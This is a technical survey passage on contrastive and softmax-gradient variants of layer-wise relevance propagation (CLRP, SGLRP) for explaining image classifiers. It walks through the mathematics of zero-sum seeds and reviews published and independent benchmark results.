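When the backward product is close to rank one, $E$ is small and the shared pattern dominates any ordinary map. But if the seed is zero-sum ($\mathbf 1^\top s = 0$), the shared pattern cancels exactly, no matter how strong the convergence, and only the remainder $Es$ is left.

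The CLRP1 seed sums to zero because the target's entry is its logit and the other classes' entries add up to the negative of that logit. In CLRP2 and contrastive Excitation Backprop, the vector $(M_n^+ - M_n^-)e_c$, one layer lower, sums to zero, and $B$ is the product of the remaining layers.

The two maps must have equal totals for the subtraction to cancel the shared pattern. If two classes have logits of 12 and 4, subtracting their raw maps gives a seed with a total of 8, which leaves $8c$, the same shared pattern as before. Gu and colleagues avoid this by giving the virtual class the target's logit.

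The columns of $B$ must have equal totals too. If their totals were $\gamma_k$ instead of one, a zero-sum seed would leave $(\gamma^\top s)\,c$, which usually isn't zero. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this well. They removed the denominators from their rule, so the relevance a neuron passed on no longer had to equal the relevance it received. On the difficult subset of PASCAL VOC, the pointing accuracy of contrastive maps on GoogLeNet fell from 72.3% to 41.6%. When they made the two maps separately with the altered rule and scaled each to the same total before subtracting, accuracy rose to 58.1%. The same scaling and subtraction raised DeconvNet's accuracy from 49.4% to 67.7%.

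Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, prove that for any linear propagation rule, one can subtract at any layer and get the same result. They call the CLRP1 comparison "mean contrast" and object that an average hides the differences among the other classes. (They prefer to weight those classes by their softmax probabilities.)

Mean contrast can affect different methods very differently. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, applied it to Grad-CAM with a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species, and the maps barely changed. They attribute this to the tiny factor in front of the other classes' maps. But that factor multiplies a sum of 199 maps, so the result can be small only if the maps largely cancel, as signed maps can. The z-plus maps are all positive and nearly proportional to one another. Once they have the same total, their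 average nearly equals the target's map, and subtracting it removes nearly everything.

### How rescaling hides the size of the difference

In the two-neuron example, the maps after three layers were (0.583, 0.417) for class A and (0.556, 0.444) for class B. With a logit of 1 for class A, CLRP1 gives the difference, (0.027, −0.027). Clipping turns this into (0.027, 0), and rescaling the brightest pixel to 1 turns it into (1, 0).

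| Layers | Contrast for class A | After clipping and rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.3, −0.3) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.027, −0.027) | (1, 0) |
| 6 | (0.0007, −0.0007) | (1, 0) |

The displayed picture is the same in all three cases, although the contrast after six layers is about 400 times smaller than after one. A sharp contrastive map therefore doesn't show that the two classes' maps differed by much. To measure the difference, one can add up the absolute values of the contrast, before clipping or rescaling, and divide by twice the logit. This gives the share of relevance that the two maps place differently. The share is 2.7% after three layers, and the contraction bound limits how large it can be. Printing it next to a contrastive map would be useful.

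In an extreme case, the columns of the backward product agree up to floating-point precision. The subtraction then leaves only rounding errors, which rescaling would also turn into a picture. Even in milder cases, a contrastive map may be less stable than the plain z-plus map, because removing the large, steady part leaves any noise large relative to what remains.

A z-plus map divides the class's logit among the pixels. The total of a clipped contrastive map measures only how far the class's map differs from the map of the other classes, so its values aren't shares of the logit.

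### Scores on photographs with several objects

Zhang and colleagues' Pointing Game provides the best evidence that the remainder is useful. They ran it on about 5,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 40,137 from COCO, where many photographs show several of the dataset's 80 object categories. The table gives the accuracy on the difficult subsets, where the target is small and at least one other category is present. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet.

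| Network | VOC, plain | VOC, contrastive | COCO, plain | COCO, contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN-S | 52.9% | 61.7% | 27.7% | 37.0% |
| VGG16 | 55.1% | 66.8% | 32.5% | 44.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4% | 72.3% | 37.1% | 48.3% |

Subtraction improved the accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points in every case. On GoogLeNet, the contrastive maps also beat CAM and plain gradients by more than 10 points on both subsets.

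By a rough calculation, a class-insensitive map could score at most about 35% on the full COCO test. The test required about 116,000 maps, an average of 2.9 categories per photograph. A map that ignored the category would always point to the same place in a photograph, so unless objects overlapped, it could hit only one of the 2.9. With GoogLeNet, the plain maps scored 43.6% and the contrastive maps 53.8%. The limit is only approximate, because Zhang and colleagues average the accuracy over categories and accept points up to 15 pixels outside an object. The contrastive maps still exceed it by a wide margin, but the plain maps may retain only a little information about the category.

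The maps stop at an intermediate layer, the fourth pooling layer for VGG16. The networks scored several positions of each non-square photograph separately, and the seed included those scores. Including them may have helped a little with location, but a photograph of 224 by 300 pixels gives VGG16 only three positions.

Contrastive maps do worse than plain maps when the task is to outline a whole object. In the test with boxes around the dominant object, the error rose from 38.7% to 57.0%. In a test on matching phrases to regions of a photograph, the contrastive maps ranked a correct region first more often for small regions (21.2% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the plain maps), but slightly less often over regions of all sizes (26.2% compared with 28.5%).

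Some of the misses may come from the network rather than the method. The contrastive map for "sink" marked the faucet, and the one for "skis" marked the ski poles. Zhang and colleagues explain that these objects often occur together, so the network may have learned to use one as evidence for the other. If so, the map correctly shows what the network used, even though the Pointing Game counts it as a miss.

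### The tests of contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues first tested CLRP on VGG16, using photographs with several objects. Both versions of CLRP marked only the zebras for "zebra" and only the elephants for "African elephant", even when herds of both stood together.

CLRP1 can remove the elephant from the zebra map, even though it gives the elephant's own map a weight of only 1/999, because the average map of the other 999 classes already covers both animals. The zebra map and the average map have the same total relevance, so if the zebra map has slightly more on the zebra, it must have slightly less elsewhere. If most of that reduction falls on the elephant, the contrast there is negative and the clipping removes it.

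On many other photographs with several objects, the maps always changed with the class but did not always make sense to people. Gu and colleagues suggest this is partly because VGG16 learned to give each picture a single label.

They then ran two tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One was a version of the Pointing Game that kept only the brightest pixels, up to a given percentage of the map's total, and counted a hit if those pixels lay inside the box around the object. Both CLRP versions were consistently more accurate than plain LRP on AlexNet and VGG16, although Guided Backprop beat them on VGG16 at high percentages.

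Gu and colleagues conclude that subtraction removes relevance from cluttered backgrounds and other objects. That is plausible, but clipping also makes a map sparser, so fewer pixels hold the same percentage of its total relevance. A sparser map is more likely to fit inside the box, whether or not it distinguishes between classes. Applying a similar cutoff to the plain maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from sparsity.

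For the ablation test, they covered a 9×9 patch at the brightest point of the map for the correct class with average pixel values. They then measured how far the activation of that class's output neuron fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Plain gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| LRP (z-plus) | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| CLRP1 | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
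| Guided Backprop | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

On AlexNet, the contrastive versions improved on plain LRP by 25% to 29% and had the highest scores. On VGG16 the improvement was only 4% to 5%, and Guided Backprop scored 21% higher than plain LRP.

Gu and colleagues treat the ablation score as a measure of how well a map discriminates between classes. The result for Guided Backprop is hard to reconcile with this, because its maps hardly change with the class, as they note. Like an occlusion test, the ablation score measures the output for only one class, so a class-insensitive map can do well. Covering a dog's eyes with a patch, for example, would probably lower the output for every breed of dog. The test also doesn't assess the rest of the map, since the patch covers less than 0.2% of a typical input image.

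A better test would cover the brightest point of the zebra map and compare how much the zebra and elephant outputs fall. The experiment with the eight toyshop neurons used this design, so it is more direct evidence that CLRP2 discriminates than the ablation scores are, although it tested hidden neurons rather than classes.

### Whether convergence remains

Sixt and colleagues agree that contrastive Excitation Backprop is more sensitive to class, but argue that neither contrastive method solves the underlying problem. The subtraction introduces negative numbers only at the top. Every layer below still multiplies by a non-negative matrix, so the backward product converges as before. They predict that contrastive Excitation Backprop would become globally class-insensitive again in a network with more dense layers. They compare the result of contrastive LRP before clipping to their almost empty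 difference map for the cat and the spaniel.

(Their formula for contrastive LRP isn't quite the one that Gu and colleagues use. It gives each of the other classes its own logit as a seed, then divides each of the two maps by its total. The difference still sums to zero, but the division could become unstable if the other logits nearly cancel.)

The derivation above supports the objection, since a zero-sum seed leaves $E$ as small as it was. But even a tiny remainder can have a useful pattern, and the pointing scores show that it often does. They also provide some evidence against the prediction about dense layers. VGG16 has two more dense layers below the last one, and GoogLeNet has none, yet subtraction helped both networks by about the same amount.

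What the remainder can still show depends on which differences fade most slowly. The following example is an inference from the formulas, not a published result. Take four pixels, two on the left of an image and two on the right, and four neurons in every layer with the same arrangement. Each neuron sends half of its relevance to its own position, 0.3 to its neighbor on the same side, and 0.1 to each position on the other side:

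$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Each layer multiplies a difference between left and right by 0.6, but a difference between two neighbors by only 0.2. Suppose that classes A and B start at the two left positions and classes C and D at the two right ones, all with a logit of 1. CLRP1 then gives these maps for A and B, after clipping and rescaling:

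| Layers | Class A | Class B | Largest value before rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0.20, 0, 0) | (0.20, 1, 0, 0) | 0.333 |
| 3 | (1, 0.86, 0, 0) | (0.86, 1, 0, 0) | 0.077 |
| 6 | (1, 0.99, 0, 0) | (0.99, 1, 0, 0) | 0.016 |

After six layers, the maps clearly separate left from right, but A and B have become almost indistinguishable. Subtraction has removed the shared pattern, but what was left has also converged, in a different way.

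Convolutional networks should behave similarly, since relevance mixes faster within a location than between distant ones. This would explain why contrastive maps can distinguish a zebra from an elephant next to it, even though the plain maps for the two classes look the same. It also suggests that contrastive maps are much less reliable for identifying which features of the zebra mattered, the kind of detail Sixt and colleagues found missing from composite maps.

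Gu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: their maps for similar classes are still similar, and they leave finer distinctions to future work. This is partly due to the choice of comparison. A terrier and a poodle both differ from the average ImageNet class by looking like a dog, so CLRP1 may mark the whole dog for both. Finding what separates the two breeds requires subtracting one breed's map from the other's.

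### Object detectors and language models

*Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector* (Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to SSD, a network that predicts the classes and positions of objects. According to the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), the method subtracts the average relevance of all the other classes, much like CLRP1. For the layers that predict positions, which have no other classes to subtract, it uses propagation rules that switch with the sign, so that the map shows whether a feature contributes positively or negatively to the prediction.

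With language models, researchers can compare two specific outputs. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of about 29,000 examples to study how models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They explained the logit of the predicted form minus the logit of the other form, and checked whether the relevance fell on the verb's subject.

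On Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and in 69% with an LRP variant that treats attention weights as constants. Random relevance scored 24%. On GPT2-small, AttnLRP scored 71% and the other variant 74%.

This subtraction has a different purpose from the one in CLRP. Arras and colleagues use it because much of a sentence supports both forms of the verb, and only the difference between the logits reflects the choice of number. They don't need it to undo a collapse caused by positive-only propagation, because they use the epsilon rule in linear layers, which keeps negative contributions. Their seed also sums to the difference between the two logits rather than to zero, so under the z-plus rule it would leave part of the shared pattern in the map.

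Arras and colleagues report scores only for the difference between two logits, not for a single logit, so we can't tell how much the subtraction helped to locate the subject.

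## Starting the backward pass from the softmax gradient

Contrastive LRP subtracts the average map of all the other classes, so it gives an elephant next to the zebra the same weight as a teapot that isn't in the picture. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use the network's probabilities to decide how much of each class to subtract. Their method, SGLRP, changes only the seed and keeps the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and the bounded-input rule at the pixels.

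### The seed

With $y_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the softmax function gives the probability

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}} .$$

The SGLRP seed for class $t$ is the derivative of $p_t$ with respect to each logit. Raising the class's own logit increases both the numerator and the denominator, while raising another class's logit increases only the denominator. This gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_t} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_n} = -p_t\,p_n \quad (n \neq t).$$

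The other classes' probabilities add up to $1-p_t$, so the entries of the softmax gradient sum to zero. As in contrastive LRP, starting the backward pass from a vector that sums to zero cancels the pattern that all classes share.

Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The seed for the first class is $(0.6 \cdot 0.4,\ -0.6 \cdot 0.3,\ -0.6 \cdot 0.1)$, or $(0.24, -0.18, -0.06)$. The table also gives the seeds for the other two classes, and compares the seeds with those of CLRP1, the version of contrastive LRP that penalizes all other classes equally. The last two columns show each seed divided by the explained class's entry.

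| Explained class | SGLRP seed | SGLRP, rescaled | CLRP1, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (0.6) | (0.24, −0.18, −0.06) | (1, −0.75, −0.25) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Second (0.3) | (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03) | (−0.86, 1, −0.14) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) |
| Third (0.1) | (−0.06, −0.03, 0.09) | (−0.67, −0.33, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) |

The difference is much larger with 1,000 classes. If "zebra" has a probability of 0.6 and "elephant" 0.3, the elephant's map makes up 75% of what SGLRP subtracts, but only 0.1% of what CLRP1 subtracts.

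### When an equal penalty misplaces relevance

Iwana and colleagues argue against the equal penalty using a small network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and three classes. The second class is the one to explain, and the second hidden neuron is closely tied to it. Penalties from the other two classes reduce this neuron's relevance to zero, and the relevance that should reach the second input goes to the third instead.

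These illustrative numbers don't come from the paper. The first three rows show how the z-plus rule divides each class's relevance among the hidden neurons.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained class (probability 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rival A (0.3) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival B (0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrast with equal penalties | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Contrast with softmax weights | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
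| Softmax weights, rivals' probabilities swapped | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal penalties, rival B removes all the relevance of neuron 2, although the network gives B a low probability. The softmax weights restore that relevance. But if B is the more probable rival, as in the last row, they penalize neuron 2 even more heavily than equal penalties do.

It is also debatable whether zero is the wrong score for neuron 2. In an earlier example, Iwana and colleagues criticize plain LRP for giving the most relevance to a neuron that strongly supports two classes, because it is specific to neither. The same reasoning would justify a low score for neuron 2. The softmax seed doesn't determine how much shared evidence should count, but it replaces an arbitrary set of rival classes with those to which the network gave substantial probability.

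### Tests by the method's authors

Iwana and colleagues tested SGLRP mainly on VGG16, which classified 69.63% of the test images correctly. On photographs of zebras and elephants from the work on contrastive LRP (CLRP), SGLRP outlined the zebras more clearly, with less background and less overlap between the animals. The map for "spider web" left out almost all of the spider, and the map for "banjo" left out the guitars and a chair. CLRP had more difficulty with a water ouzel, perhaps because it penalizes all other classes equally, which gives little weight to ImageNet's roughly 60 bird classes. Maps from ResNet152 and DenseNet121 looked similar to those from VGG16, but all the LRP methods gave very sparse maps on InceptionV3.

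They then used 50,000 ImageNet images to compare SGLRP with plain LRP, CLRP, random points and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse Grad-CAM map with the fine detail of Guided Backprop. In the first two tests, they masked the brightest point of the map, as in the work on CLRP, but with patches 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 pixels wide. They measured how much the explained class's probability fell.

| Test | SGLRP against the other LRP methods | SGLRP against Guided Grad-CAM |
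| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch masking, true class | Larger fall at every patch size | Slightly smaller fall from 5 pixels upward |
| Patch masking, second most probable class | Larger fall at every patch size | Larger fall at every patch size |
| Pointing game | Highest accuracy | Lower accuracy below 67% of the positive pixels, higher from there on |

The test on the second most probable class is the most informative, because finding the main object isn't enough to do well on it. Masking the brightest point of the plain LRP map made this class *more* probable, as did masking a random point, probably because both points tended to lie on the object of the most probable class and covering them weakened the evidence for that class. Guided Grad-CAM did worse than CLRP on this test at every patch size.

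This is good evidence that the softmax seed can find regions that matter for a particular class. However, the test somewhat favors SGLRP because it scores the maps using the same probability whose gradient forms the seed. The second most probable class can also be a similar breed of the same animal, so the result doesn't always concern a second object.

For the pointing game, Iwana and colleagues adopted the stricter version by Gu and colleagues. Their formula divides hits by the total of hits and misses. If each pixel were counted separately, random points would score about the share of the image that the box covers, which is often substantial on ImageNet. But they report a random baseline near zero, which suggests that an image counted as a hit only if all the selected pixels were inside the box. As in the tests of contrastive LRP, some of the advantage over plain LRP may therefore come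 from clipping.

SGLRP did poorly when the labeled object filled the whole picture, as in a close-up of an odometer, and when it was only a minor part, as in a picture labeled "chocolate sauce". CLRP had the same problems. Iwana and colleagues attribute the failure on the chocolate sauce picture to the other classes overwhelming the target.

### Independent tests

Two other groups compared the methods and got less favorable results. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, used VGG-16 with batch normalization. They kept the half of each image that a map rated highest, blurred the rest, and measured the average percentage drop in the class's probability. They also added and removed pixels gradually, in order of relevance, and measured how much of the relevance lay inside the box around the object.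 The last test used 500 images and the others used 2,000.

| Measure | LRP | CLRP | SGLRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 25.48 | 30.64 | 40.62 |
| Images whose probability rose | 25.00% | 24.15% | 21.75% |
| Insertion score minus deletion score | 0.454 | 0.376 | 0.293 |
| Share of relevance inside the box | 0.484 | 0.595 | 0.521 |

SGLRP was the least faithful of the three and localized only slightly better than plain LRP. Qiu and colleagues found that it could mark every pixel of the target object as negative, which might lead people to think the network ignored the object.

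Their comparison is not entirely even. If less than half of a map was positive, they kept only the positive pixels. Plain LRP maps are positive almost everywhere, so these maps always kept half of the image, whereas the contrastive maps could keep much less. The tests also explain only one class per image, so they don't penalize plain LRP for ignoring the class. But the finding that SGLRP can mark a whole object as negative doesn't depend on either choice.

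Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, removed pixels from VGG-19's input images, starting with the least relevant. With a good relevance map, the classification should stay correct for longer. Measured by the area under the accuracy curve, plain LRP scored 26.8 whether they explained the predicted class or the true one. SGLRP scored 29.9 for the predicted class and 32.4 for the true class, and CLRP scored 29.8 and 31.6. Using the true class should help a class-sensitive method when the network's prediction is wrong, but it made no difference to plain LRP's score.

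The order of removal may explain why contrastive maps beat plain LRP here but not in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. Pixels that support a rival class are among the first removed, which helps the target class win. Gur and colleagues nevertheless found the contrastive maps strongly biased toward edges. On ImageNet images with outlined objects, SGLRP correctly classified 54.5% of pixels as object or background, compared with 74.9% for plain LRP. On PASCAL VOC, where many images show several classes, SGLRP had higher pixel accuracy than plain LRP (73.1% against 66.6%) but lower average precision (32.6% against 40.8%).

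### The same weights as the gradient of the probability

For ordinary gradients, there is a good reason to start from the probability. If an input raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so the input has no influence on the classification. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the gradient of the probability is zero for such an input, whereas the gradient of a single logit can be arbitrarily large. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by adding the same term to every logit of a network. The term depended on one corner of the last pooling layer. This left the probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps that started from the probability unchanged, but strongly distorted the maps that started from the logit.

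Wang and Wang show that starting from the probability amounts to a weighted contrast between classes. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p_t = \sum_k \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_k}\nabla y_k = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla y_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t} .$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ sum to one and are the probabilities that the other classes would have if class $t$ were removed from the softmax. The same decomposition holds for gradient times input and for Grad-CAM without its final clipping step. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives an equivalent formula for Grad-CAM and proposes a new score to overcome the drawbacks of both logits and probabilities.

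Wang and Wang include LRP among the methods that fit their scheme, but by LRP they mean the z rule, which equals gradient times input. They call SGLRP's use of the softmax gradient as a seed "insufficiently justified". The rest of this subsection shows what the two approaches share, but it is an inference from the formulas, not a published result.

Let $P_c$ be the z-plus map for class $c$ when the seed has a single entry of 1. The backward pass is linear in the seed, so before clipping, the SGLRP map is

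$$R = p_t(1-p_t)\,P_t - \sum_{s \neq t} p_t p_s P_s = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(P_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s P_s\Big) .$$

The weights are the same as in Wang and Wang's formula, but each $P_c$ sums to one instead of to the class's logit, so the shared pattern cancels. Weighting ordinary LRP maps in the same way usually wouldn't cancel it.

The drawback is that SGLRP compares the shares of relevance within each class, not the amounts that an input adds to the logits. Suppose that the last layer has one neuron for the object and one for the background:

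| | Object | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution to the explained class | 4 | 2 |
| Contribution to its only rival | 3 | 1 |
| Difference in contributions | 1 | 1 |
| Share in the explained class | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Share in the rival | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Difference in shares | −0.083 | 0.083 |

The object and the background each favor the explained class by one unit. Gradient times input would give them equal positive values, but SGLRP gives the object a negative value, and clipping then leaves only the background. This could be one cause of the negative relevance that Qiu and colleagues observed on objects. For the same reason, an input that adds equally to every logit can still receive relevance from SGLRP, so the z-plus rule loses the property that makes the softmax gradient attractive.

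### The 2025 reproduction

Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast with gradients, Grad-CAM and a related method, not with the z-plus rule. In one experiment, they took images for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a map marked as positive, or only the negative ones, and blurred the rest. They then measured the probability of each of the top two classes relative to the other. Eriksson and colleagues repeated this with their bird-species network, and made sure that both kinds of map blurred the same number of pixels. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

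| Explained class and regions kept | Wang and Wang, from logit | Wang and Wang, from probability | Eriksson et al., from logit | Eriksson et al., from probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First class (0.71 before), positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| First class, negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class (0.29 before), positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
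| Second class, negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The reproduction agrees closely with the original. The largest effect is for the second class, whose relative probability rises from 0.29 to over 0.75 when only its positive regions remain. However, the heatmaps showed much larger negative areas than those in the original paper, possibly because Wang and Wang did not describe how they displayed theirs.

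Eriksson and colleagues found an error in another experiment, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction of the explanation's sign. The published equation was meant to keep every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range from 0 to 1. It swapped the minimum and maximum, so it enforced neither limit, and its step indices were also wrong. The corrected rule keeps each pixel between $\max(x^0-\epsilon, 0)$ and $\min(x^0+\epsilon, 1)$, where $x^0$ is the original value. The swapped limits probably had little effect on the size of the change, since $n$ steps of size $\epsilon/n$ can't move a pixel by more than $\epsilon$. A wrong setting hindered the reproduction more, because the paper gave $\epsilon$ as 0.001, but Wang and Wang confirmed that they had used 0.003.

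With these corrections, the main finding held. Following the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, while following the plain gradient raised the logit. Eriksson and colleagues note that this is expected, because the gradient of the probability should be better at changing the probability. They consider the heatmaps the more valuable contribution. The method also worked on a vision transformer, although the Grad-CAM maps were mostly meaningless and only an attention-based method gave sensible ones.

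### Confident predictions and the choice of rivals

The seed's largest entry, $p_t(1-p_t)$, is 0.24 for a probability of 0.6 but only 0.0099 for 0.99 and 0.0001 for 0.9999. The raw map therefore weakens as the network becomes more certain, so its strength can't be used to compare images. Rescaling each map hides these differences in strength. In single precision, though, $p_t$ rounds to exactly 1 once the other classes' probabilities total less than about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. If the software then computes $1-p_t$ by subtraction, the target's entry is zero and the remaining entries are negative, so the clipped map is empty.

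The seed $(1, -\alpha_s)$ avoids this if one calculates the weights directly from the other classes' logits, and it gives the same map after rescaling. Lerma and Lucas suggest starting from the logarithm of the probability. This removes the factor $p_t$, which helps with improbable classes, but the remaining factor $1-p_t$ still vanishes for confident predictions.

Correcting the scale doesn't change how SGLRP weights the rival classes relative to each other. If "zebra" has a probability of 0.999 and another class has 0.0006, that class still makes up 60% of what SGLRP subtracts. The map then mostly shows how the zebra differs from a class to which the network assigned almost no probability.

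Grad-CAM behaves differently in this case. Eriksson and colleagues found that, for bird images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, maps from the logit and from the probability had almost the same positive regions. When they kept only these regions, the top class had a probability of 0.981 and 0.979, respectively. They explain that the other classes' maps largely cancel one another and that maps for high logits are stronger. Neither happens with the z-plus maps in SGLRP, so the shared pattern disappears however confident the network is.

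When two classes hold nearly all the probability, their SGLRP maps are almost exact opposites before clipping and barely overlap afterward. This holds even if the plain maps differ only slightly, so low similarity between the clipped maps is weak evidence of class sensitivity. The lower layers still converge toward rank one, so the details inside an object may be no more reliable than in other contrastive maps.

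Gur and colleagues replace the probabilities in their own method with scores that depend on how close each class is to the explained one, so that the predicted class does not dominate. Any such weighting changes what the map shows. For example, the SGLRP map for "spider web" leaves out the spider. The network may well use a spider as evidence for a web, but SGLRP removes the spider because it is stronger evidence for a class of spider. The map reasonably explains why the network chose "spider web" rather than a spider, but it is misleading about what supports "spider web".

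Wang and Wang likewise conclude that maps from the logit localize objects better than maps from the probability, which bring out the contrast between classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found better localization with logits for gradient-based methods and methods that integrate gradients, although methods of the CAM family tended to do better with probabilities. To compare specific classes, a user can choose the seed directly instead of using the softmax gradient. For example, a seed of 1 for "zebra" and −1 for "elephant" compares just those two classes in a single backward pass.
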